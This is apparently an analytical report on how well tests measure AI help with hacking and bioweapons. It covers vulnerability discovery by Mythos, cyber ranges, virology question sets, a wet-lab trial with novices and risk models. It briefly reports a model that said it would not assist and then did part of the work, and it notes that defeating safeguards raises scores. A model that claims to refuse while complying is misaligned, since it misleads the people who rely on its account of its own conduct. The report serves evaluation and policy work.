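When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it claimed a leap in finding software flaws and in *exploiting* them, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos had found subtle flaws that had remained for years in heavily tested programs. It could often turn a flaw into an attack that let an intruder run any code on the target, which earlier models had rarely managed. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software.

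Those repairs let outsiders check part of the claim. Software makers have their own reasons to find out whether a reported flaw is real, and they normally patch it if it is. Many flaws are also listed in a public catalogue. Researchers can then compare the program before and after the patch, without trusting Anthropic or needing access to Mythos.

Epoch counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded in this catalogue. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. More may have appeared since, because flaws often enter the catalogue some time after they are discovered.

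A patch confirms that a flaw existed, but not that only Mythos could have found it. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so organisations began searching much harder, which Epoch thinks could explain some of the increase. Epoch also cites the start-up AISLE, which says that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

Organisations that used Mythos disagreed about how good it was. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered it as good as elite security researchers, although Mythos found no new kinds of flaw. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Both judgements could be right, because several AI tools had already searched curl's code and may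 have left little to find.

Epoch concluded that Mythos was clearly a large improvement at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch was less sure how much better Mythos was at finding flaws, and the patches, which were the easiest evidence for outsiders to check, are mostly evidence of that skill. The evidence that Mythos was better at exploiting flaws came mainly from test scores and Anthropic's own trials.

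Other tests on real software have found large gains. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI on an evaluation that used real systems, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra found two previously unknown flaws by itself in one of OpenAI's tests. The AI Security Institute tried several models on a copy of its own research platform and fixed several real problems they helped it find. As the platform's owner, the institute could confirm the results directly.

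### What the tests leave out

The largest omission is a human defender. Zero Energy had automatic protection against malicious software, but no security team to investigate an alert and cut off the intruder. The Last Ones didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so an easily detected attack could score as well as a stealthy one.

An exercise by human hackers shows how much this could matter. A team from the US cybersecurity agency CISA broke into two organisations that had agreed to be tested. One, a water facility, quickly detected and blocked the intruders, while the other, a government organisation, failed to act on its security alerts (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails*). Zero Energy is more like the government organisation than the water facility. An attacker who can choose between many targets may only need to succeed against the badly defended ones.

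In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at RAND argue that tests probably now need people who can detect and counter an attack, because the simpler settings are no longer hard enough for current models. Adding defenders makes tests more realistic, but such tests cost much more, and their results are harder to interpret because they depend on how good the defenders are. Hacking ability would then be less easy to measure than it has been.

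The tests also begin after somebody has chosen a target. In Zero Energy, success meant getting administrative control of one part of the network. A thief would still have to find something worth stealing and get it out, and an extortionist would have to persuade the victim to pay. Someone trying to cause a blackout would need to know which systems to disrupt and how quickly engineers could restore them. The score doesn't measure these steps, so the same successful run could correspond to a minor theft or a disaster.

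The results also don't measure uplift, meaning how much the models would help a human attacker. An attacker might get further by correcting the models' mistakes, or might already have the skills to do without them. The institute describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve on them. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's paper on its first two ranges, supports the point about budgets. Models kept getting further as testers gave them more computing power, with no sign of a limit.

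### Was catastrophic cyber risk overstated in 2025?

In 2025 there was a good case that warnings about catastrophic AI hacking went beyond the evidence. Models could solve separate exercises but couldn't complete a long attack. OpenAI said its models only sped up old methods, and even the Chinese espionage campaign still needed skilled people. A successful break-in also usually falls far short of a catastrophe, because victims can disconnect machines, restore data and repair the flaw.

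The first part of that case didn't last. As of February 2026, the best model the institute had tested completed about half the steps of The Last Ones on average. Two months later Mythos finished the whole attack, and by December the institute needed a harder range than Zero Energy. The institute's November 2025 trend implied that time horizons would grow a little less than threefold in a year. The February estimate implied almost sixfold growth, and the next models exceeded that rate too.

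Both Astra models developed new techniques when known ones didn't work, which also makes the claim that AI only speeds up old methods much weaker. This supports OpenAI's decision to rate them "Critical" for cyber, the highest level in its safety framework. A model can reach that level by carrying out a new kind of attack from start to finish against a hardened target, given only a broad goal. But most of the methods criminals used in 2026 may still have been familiar, as most of those in the Binance theft were.

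The sceptics' argument about catastrophe has held up better, partly because nobody has tested it. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos on several tests and that its release didn't lead to a cyber catastrophe, which is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But Epoch's broader comparison put GPT-5.5 well behind the version of Mythos that Anthropic's partners received, and a few months without a disaster can't rule out a rare one. The sceptics of 2025 were right about the models they had, but anyone who expected years of safety because those models were weak was wrong.

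### What an official can learn from a score

An official doesn't need technical training to understand that a model broke into a protected network in 12 out of 12 attempts. A patched flaw is even more concrete, because the software's maker has agreed that the problem was real and the official's own department may have to install the update. A biology score usually takes more explaining, because it comes from a safe substitute for the dangerous task. This is a strong reason to expect cyber results to attract attention sooner, even if the models behind the cyber and biology results are equally dangerous.

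*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) led with the model's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That figure can mislead, because the median run took almost three times as long. Thesis9 points out that some coverage also compared those five hours with the five months people had spent building the range. Building the range is a different task from passing the test, so the comparison doesn't show how AI hackers compare with human ones.

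The number of patches is an even worse measure of danger. If defenders find and fix three times as many flaws as before, attackers have fewer left to use, so a record month for patches may leave software safer. It could also mean that attackers will soon find flaws just as quickly. To tell which is more likely, an official would need to know who has access to similar models and how soon organisations install the patches, and test results show neither.

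Officials were still right to take the 2026 results seriously, because the tests were good enough to make the rise in hacking ability hard to dispute. But the results were no basis for concluding that cyber was more dangerous than biology, because none of the tests measured biological ability or compared the harm that misuse in each field could cause.

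## Tests of AI help with biology: question sets, human trials and proxy tasks

Unlike a hacking test, every test of biological ability has to use a *proxy task*, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. The result depends heavily on which proxy is used. By April 2026 a model could answer practical virology questions better than every expert who had taken the test. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, run in summer 2025, novices with AI models completed the main tasks about as rarely as novices with only the internet.

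### Why nobody can test the dangerous act

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop or produce biological weapons, and many countries have made doing so a crime. To find out whether an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon, a government would have to make one. It might argue that the test was protective work, which the treaty allows, but other countries could hardly distinguish it from a weapons programme. The treaty has no inspection system that might reassure them. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley urges the treaty's members to add one.

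Such a test would be too dangerous to run even if it were legal. If it succeeded, it would create something that could leak or be stolen, and the participants would know how to make more. Even harmless experiments need oversight. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ethics board approved the 2025 trial and that a panel of biosecurity, virology and national security specialists had to authorise publication.

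Testers also hold back part of what they learn. In its published assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio quoted an answer in which the model declined to recommend a design tool and then named several suitable ones. SecureBio sensibly replaced the tools' names and the purpose of the task with placeholders, so readers can't judge how dangerous the answer was.

AI companies' own reports have gaps too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025 with a proposed reporting standard called STREAM. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) write in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that none of the reports met the whole standard.

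Laboratory trials are also slow and expensive. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run it. AI companies released four new leading models during the trial. By contrast, running a model through even the hardest simulated network typically cost a few hundred dollars. METR considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, because some question sets cost about as much as the trial did.

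### Question sets

The best-known question set is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, many of which include an image, test practical virology lab work, especially troubleshooting experiments. The questions cover methods that could be misused but leave out openly hazardous material.

GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on this test in April 2026, and SecureBio found that it beat every expert who had taken the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, puts the experts' score at 21.1% on the questions without images, which gives a rough idea of their level.

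Reflection tested its model, Beam, on only those text questions, which left out 172 of the 279 questions in its version of the test. Someone stuck on a laboratory problem may need a model to look at a photograph and recognise what has gone wrong, and a text-only score can't measure that ability. Scores from different versions of the test are also hard to compare, even though the versions share a name.

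Scores are harder to interpret when a model refuses to answer some questions. On a second SecureBio test, which covers pathogens that worry specialists more, GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions and the older Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. If a model refuses 35 out of 100 questions and gets 39 of the other 65 right, it scores 39% if refusals count as wrong answers and 60% if the testers leave them out.

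The lower figure is closer to what an ordinary user would get, and the higher one to what someone might get by defeating the safeguards. But the higher figure can be misleading too, because the questions a model doesn't refuse may be unusually easy. Some refusals also contain help. In several of SecureBio's longer tasks, GPT-5.5 responded that it wouldn't assist and then did part of the work.

SecureBio combines several of its tests into one score, the Bio Capabilities Index. The tests range from laboratory troubleshooting to writing code that operates laboratory machines. According to SecureBio, the index uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so that models that took different tests can be compared.

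Scores on the index have risen steadily over successive generations of models. But some newer models score below older ones from the same company because their developers have trained or equipped them to refuse risky requests. SecureBio says the trend is still upward when refusals count against a model. An official who saw only the fall in one company's scores might wrongly conclude that its newer models were less capable in biology.

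A commenter on SecureBio's August essay asked how anyone could prove that a higher index makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, rather than just that models have become better at structured tests. Question sets cannot answer this because they test the model without a human user.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested how much AI models help novices solve computer-based biology problems. The novices worked through eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had also attempted four of the sets, and novices with AI outperformed them on three.

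The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices weren't getting full use of them. Even so, the uplift was large and well measured. If results from computer-based tests carried over directly to the laboratory, a trial there should have found a large effect.

### Planning studies

In planning studies, people write out how they would carry out an attack, and experts grade the plans. RAND ran an early one with models from summer 2023 and published the results in January 2024. Some of the 15 teams had a language model and the internet, and the others had only the internet. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 64% of the time.

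OpenAI published another trial the same month, with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. Half of each group could use a version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards than the public one. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the average accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. These results were reassuring about the models of 2023, but they provide almost no evidence about those of late 2026.

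Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked for Amazon at the time, tried to make such studies more rigorous. The participants who planned biological attacks had taken at least one college course in the life sciences but had not finished a degree in them. One group planned with a model from the start, another had only public tools, and a third planned without the model and then used it to revise its plans. This let the researchers measure how much the model helped people write a new plan separately from how much it helped them improve an existing one. The graders didn't know which group had written each plan.

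The model sometimes gave instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but the study confirmed a material increase in ability only for radiological weapons. So a model can explain something expertly without the student producing a much better plan. The study doesn't rule out an increase in biology, because whether an increase is confirmed depends on the size of the study and the threshold the researchers chose.

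Experts may get more out of models than novices do. In a 2026 trial that Anthropic reported alongside Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with a model averaged 64% of the available marks, significantly more than the 37% averaged by those without one. Even the best plan had flaws that the graders thought would stop it from being fully viable.

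All these studies rely on people's judgement of a document. Nobody can check a grader's opinion of a biological attack plan by carrying out the plan. Graders may be too impressed by fluent writing, or too sure that a small mistake would make the plan fail.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The 2025 trial tested whether AI helps people do hands-on laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone towards stated goals, with no protocols and no teaching beyond safety and a half-day introduction to using AI.

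Five tasks, using harmless materials, together modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main result was how many people completed the three central tasks.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Kept cells growing successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

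Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. People with AI also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across the four main tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of people with AI reached the step. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading a description of it.

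In both groups, far fewer people completed the central tasks than forecasters had expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. On average, they expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. METR says several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the results.

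The participants used the best models available between June and August 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, without the filters that block dangerous requests. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. By December 2026, all of these models were well over a year old. Earlier hands-on trials had at most ten participants or were much shorter. Nobody has yet published a trial of similar size with the models of late 2026. Reflection reported in November that its laboratory trials of Beam were at an early stage.

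### Worked example: what nine successes can show

Nine of the 153 participants completed the central tasks, four with AI and five without. The *risk ratio*, which is the AI group's completion rate divided by the other group's, was 0.79, so AI appeared to make novices about a fifth less likely to succeed. If three more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.38, and AI would have appeared to make novices more than a third more likely to succeed.

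Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which means roughly that the results are compatible with any true ratio in that range. At a ratio of 0.24, AI would cut a novice's chance of success by about three quarters, and at 2.62, AI would multiply it by more than two and a half. A ratio of 1, meaning no effect, is well within the range.

A sizeable benefit from AI could still produce this result. If AI raised the completion rate from 4% to 10%, a trial of this size would average about three successes in the internet group and eight in the AI group. The internet group would still have more successes about one time in 20, by chance.

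Smaller benefits are easier to miss. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%. A trial would need roughly 300 to 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

The trial would have been big enough if the tasks had been easier. Its designers assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, and about 75 people per group would have been more than enough to detect that gap. Because so few people succeeded, most participants' results provided very little information about the main question.

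Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Together with the results on intermediate steps, it makes a modest benefit more likely than none. It also makes a fourfold improvement, like the one Zhang found on computer-based tasks, very unlikely for mid-2025 models.

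### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

SecureBio and RAND later re-examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. In one of the three central tasks, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method before starting the hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group who requested the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded at the task. In that analysis, the other 44 appeared to have failed for lack of manual skill.

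Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that many of the 56 participants requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. If the 12 successes came from those 29, their success rate was 41%, compared with 21% for all 56. The models often gave wrong advice, including on steps that need only a computer.

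The people who chose correctly may also have been more careful or more talented, so better advice might not have helped the others as much. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12, but that is close to a best case.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This is a good reason not to treat the 2025 result as reassurance about current models, but nobody has yet tested the prediction in a new laboratory trial with novices.

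### The dispute over tacit knowledge

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. If making a biological weapon depends on it, a chatbot that supplies only words may not help much. Peppin and colleagues wrote in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that research on AI and biological risk was new, often speculative and weak in its methods. They thought the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

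Ben Ouagrham-Gormley goes further and argues from the history of weapons programmes that even detailed instructions are not enough. A Soviet institute sent detailed protocols and samples for one weapon to a factory in Kazakhstan, whose staff still couldn't produce it. They made progress only after scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three more years. She also says that some knowledge is divided among the members of a team, so an AI tutor can't pass it on to one person.

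SecureBio made the opposite case in October 2026. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. By their estimate, learning to follow a whole protocol takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which thousands of secondary-school students learn every year.

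Brent and McKelvey (2025) likewise warn in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They argue that existing models can already guide motivated people through developing biological weapons.

The Active Site trial offers evidence for both sides. More than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells growing, which the trial's designers had expected to be hard without a teacher. This supports Jia and colleagues. But fewer than one in 15 participants completed all three central tasks, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, and didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Someone without a laboratory would have had more to do, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect most of the difficulty to come after the stage that the trial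 modelled.

The reanalysis also bears on her argument that novices can't tell when a model is wrong. Many participants did follow bad advice, as she would predict. But this argument would weaken as models become more reliable, because novices would have less need to judge the advice. Her argument about hands-on skill and teamwork would still hold.

Some of the dispute is about which attack people have in mind. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes largely from organisations that wanted large quantities of dependable weapons, while Jia and colleagues are considering someone who would settle for a much cruder result. Both could be right about their own case, so asking a government adviser whether tacit knowledge protects us is not very useful unless the question specifies the attacker and their goal.

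### What developers concluded about the models of late 2026

Companies can't wait years for this dispute to be settled before releasing a model, so they judge from the tests they have. Anthropic uses two levels: CB-1 for models that could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 for models that could help make a new one. In June 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 at CB-1 but below CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The company thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

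In August, Anthropic added that Fable 5, the public version, could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. In September, it assessed Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and reached the same conclusion as in June, again with some uncertainty. It rated the pair higher on cyber than any model it had released before. With version 5.2, it offered the public a model with biological safeguards and let biomedical organisations apply for one without the same restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

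These are the company's opinions about the evidence as a whole, and outsiders can't reproduce them the way the AI Security Institute can rerun an attack on a network. Anthropic's growing uncertainty is still informative, because a company that only wanted to reassure customers would not have said its judgement had become less clear.

Question sets are also getting closer to daily laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 tasks in which a model must interpret raw results from routine experiments. According to OpenAI, older tests relied on tidy images chosen for scientific papers, while real experiments often fail or produce contradictory results. Doing well on such tasks would be better evidence that a model can give practical help than doing well on textbook questions, but a person would still have to do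 the experiment.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models could provide expert-level laboratory instructions, but that it was difficult to assess how much the need for materials, equipment and skill still held people back. The report came out in February 2026, before Mythos, so its description of model capabilities is out of date. The effect of these barriers is still uncertain because no later trial has measured it.

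### From a score to a danger

A score on a biology test is evidence of danger only under further assumptions about the user, the laboratory and the later steps needed to cause harm. A hacking test can require fewer such assumptions, because a model that takes over a test network has carried out much of the dangerous act itself.

Those assumptions can change which model looks more dangerous. Suppose an attack needs three steps and a novice has a 20% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all three is then 0.8%. If one model raises the chance on the first step to 90% and doesn't help with the others, the overall chance becomes 3.6%. If another model raises the chance on every step to 40%, the overall chance becomes 6.4%. The second model is more dangerous, but it would score far lower on a test of the first step alone.

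How much AI helps also depends on who the user is. A state laboratory may already have a 90% chance of success at every step, which leaves AI little to add in percentage terms. But a small improvement to a serious programme could matter more than a large one to an amateur with almost no chance of success. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) therefore recommends measuring uplift separately for different groups of users, and separately for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure. It warns against directly comparing estimates from studies as different as Zhang's and Active Site's.

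High scores do carry some information about danger. While models did worse than experts on written questions, companies could cite those scores as a reason to think the risk was low. Models have now outscored the experts, so METR argues that question sets alone can no longer provide that reassurance. It proposes running laboratory trials about every six months to check what the cheaper tests mean. Until someone repeats the 2025 trial with current models and many more participants, an official who reads that a model has outscored every virologist won't know how much the danger has grown.

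## Expert judgements and estimates of relative danger

Anyone who argues that cyber gets more attention than its danger deserves needs an estimate of that danger that doesn't depend on attention. Four studies published in 2025 and 2026 offer some help, but none ranks cyber misuse against biological misuse. The largest puts both in the same category, and the other three each cover only one. Together they show which assumptions a ranking would depend on. For biology, the most important assumption is how many people would try to start an epidemic.

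### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. It surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed every round. The survey covered 24 risks, including false information, loss of privacy and the centralisation of power. The experts judged the severity only of risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

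For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that nobody would take further measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations would take practical, cost-effective ones. They also judged who was most vulnerable and who was responsible, and chose the three risks that concerned them most.

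The category "weapons & cyberattacks" was at or near the top throughout. Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, tied with two other risks for the highest score. The experts put its chance of causing catastrophic harm at 21% without further measures (95% confidence interval 15% to 28%) and 12% with them. About 27% of the experts chose it as one of their three main concerns, more than any other risk.

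But this category includes AI-written malware, biological and nuclear weapons, and autonomous weapons. An expert who feared only pandemics and one who feared only attacks on power grids could have given identical answers. Another category, "dangerous capabilities", also mixes hacking with weapons development. The survey therefore can't show which of the two risks the experts considered worse.

Separating them would not have been enough, because the severity scale puts very different harms at the same level. "Severe" covers losses of $100 million to $10 billion and death tolls of up to a million, so the $6.3 billion Binance theft and an epidemic that killed 900,000 people would both count as severe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm. The scale also has a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", where a cyberattack that cost $50 billion would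 fall.

The probabilities also look high. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often consider extreme outcomes much more likely than superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be unusually worried about it. The results are good evidence that these experts take weapons and cyberattacks seriously, but there is some reason to doubt the exact percentages.

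### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* covers only biology. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put this at 0.3%.

The institute then asked how the forecast would change if AI reached certain abilities by early 2026. If a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert's forecast rose to 1.5%. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, it rose to 1.25%. The second scenario sounds much more dangerous, because it requires people to succeed in a laboratory and not just a model to answer questions. The experts may have had a general sense that better AI would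 multiply the risk by four or five, without distinguishing carefully between the scenarios.

Most participants expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Experts who stood by their answers would have to accept that the yearly risk was already about 1.5%. Experts could instead reasonably decide that the test mattered less than they had thought, especially after the 2025 laboratory trial found little benefit from AI on its main tasks.

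The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts'. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because superforecasters don't usually work on biosecurity and have less reason to exaggerate its importance. But similar medians can hide wide disagreement within each group, and participants disagreed a lot about the details behind the forecasts.

### From the number of possible attackers to expected deaths

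In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) of the research organisation GovAI used some of those detailed answers to estimate the danger of attacks in which individuals or groups of up to five people make a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The estimate excludes governments, larger terrorist groups and diseases that don't spread between people.

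The estimate starts with the number of people who have the relevant education and enough money, and then narrows it down. These are Righetti's central values for a world without much help from AI, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Assumption | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
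| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Of those, could overcome the practical obstacles outside one | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Would try in a given year, per million people | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |

Multiplying the first three rows gives 19,500 capable biology PhDs, 52,000 capable graduates and 26,000 others. Applying the last row to each group gives about 0.0077 attacks a year, or one every 130 years. Righetti assumes a 20% chance (10–40%) that an attack becomes an epidemic, which makes the yearly chance of an epidemic about 0.15%. If an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average (0.1–10 million), the expected toll is about 3,800 deaths a year.

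Righetti's own estimate is 2,000 deaths a year, with a range of 146 to 35,000. It is lower because it is the median of many simulations in which every assumption varies. The median is a cautious choice, since relative danger depends on the average, which a few very bad simulations pull up. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, as quantities this uncertain often do, the average is about four times the median.

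For the AI scenario, Righetti supposes that a model enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make influenza virus and also helps people write satisfactory attack plans. The laboratory success rate rises to 40% for biology PhDs, 11% for graduates and 1% for others. Righetti also assumes that graduates and others become twice as likely to try, because they expect to be more likely to succeed. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises to about 1% (0.15–13%), and the median toll to 14,000 deaths (1,200–305,000). Valuing each of the 12,000 extra deaths at $8.75 million, a figure based on US government practice, gives a cost of about $100 billion a year.

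The expected attackers also change. Without AI, biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the expected attacks, but in the AI scenario science graduates account for about 60%, because there are so many of them.

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The median estimate across both groups rose from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000 with AI, about half the increase Righetti expected. They had read a draft with his figures before answering, which probably pulled their estimates closer to his.

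### Changing the weakest assumption

Righetti says the evidence is weakest on what share of people would try to cause an epidemic and whether the viruses they made would spread. The share who would try is especially uncertain. One of his comparisons, based on roughly two past plotters who might have chosen an epidemic if they could, suggests about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Another, based on plots to assassinate US presidents, suggests about 0.1. Some of the surveyed forecasters gave much higher figures.

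His central values could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which is also the range he gives for biology PhDs and science graduates. Changing the rate for everyone by that factor changes the result in proportion:

| Share of people who would try | Yearly chance of an epidemic with AI | Extra deaths a year due to AI | Value of those deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of Righetti's | 0.1% | 1,200 | $10 billion |
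| Righetti's | 1% | 12,000 | $100 billion |
| Ten times Righetti's | 10% | 120,000 | $1 trillion |

Nearly half of the increase in the AI scenario comes from the assumption that AI would make people more willing to try. Without it, the central values give a yearly chance of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. This assumption is a guess about motivation, and tests of a model's biological ability could not check it.

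Low visibility makes this guess harder. Righetti counts about eight public incidents in the United States this century involving ricin, a poison made from castor beans, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists he interviewed strongly believed there were really more than ten a year. If the public record misses a similar share of attempts to make a virus, an estimate based on it could be far too low. But many of the unreported ricin cases may be crude efforts by people who would never manage anything harder.

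### A model of losses from AI-enabled hacking

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that few publications have laid the groundwork for modelling AI-enabled risks. In one of the most detailed for cyber, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack.

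One of the nine involves gangs that break into small firms through a software flaw, steal their data and lock their files. Murray and colleagues began with about 700 *affiliates*, the people and groups who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by someone else. They estimated that 200 of these were groups of about ten people and that 80 of those groups attacked small firms. They estimated that about 32 of the 80 both stole and locked data, and that about ten of the 32 got in through software flaws, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

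The experts estimated that each group makes 200 attempts a year (75–500) and that about 10% succeed. Ten groups would therefore carry out about 200 successful attacks a year. The total ranges from about 8, using the lowest values for groups and attempts, to 2,000, using the highest. Even in cyber, where victims usually know they have been attacked, the estimate spans more than two orders of magnitude. Criminals rarely publish their failures, and many victims keep quiet to protect their reputations.

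To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor in the small-firm scenario would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular hacking exercises. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. Both groups estimated the small-firm scenario, where the human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the imaginary ones did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

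With the best models of autumn 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, ransomware against large firms and the most sophisticated espionage. Murray and colleagues attribute the declines partly to the simulated experts' predictions that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrow ranges in those predictions. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

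Expected losses were much higher for an AI model that could solve every exercise in the two test sets. By spring 2026, Mythos had come close to the maximum score on one of those sets, Cybench, so part of this hypothetical case has already happened. The estimate does not account for improvements in defences, which could offset some of the increase.

### Can the two results be compared?

The two results don't show which field is more dangerous. Righetti estimates deaths under a hypothetical improvement in AI, while Murray and colleagues estimate financial losses at particular levels of hacking ability. Each estimate also covers only part of its field.

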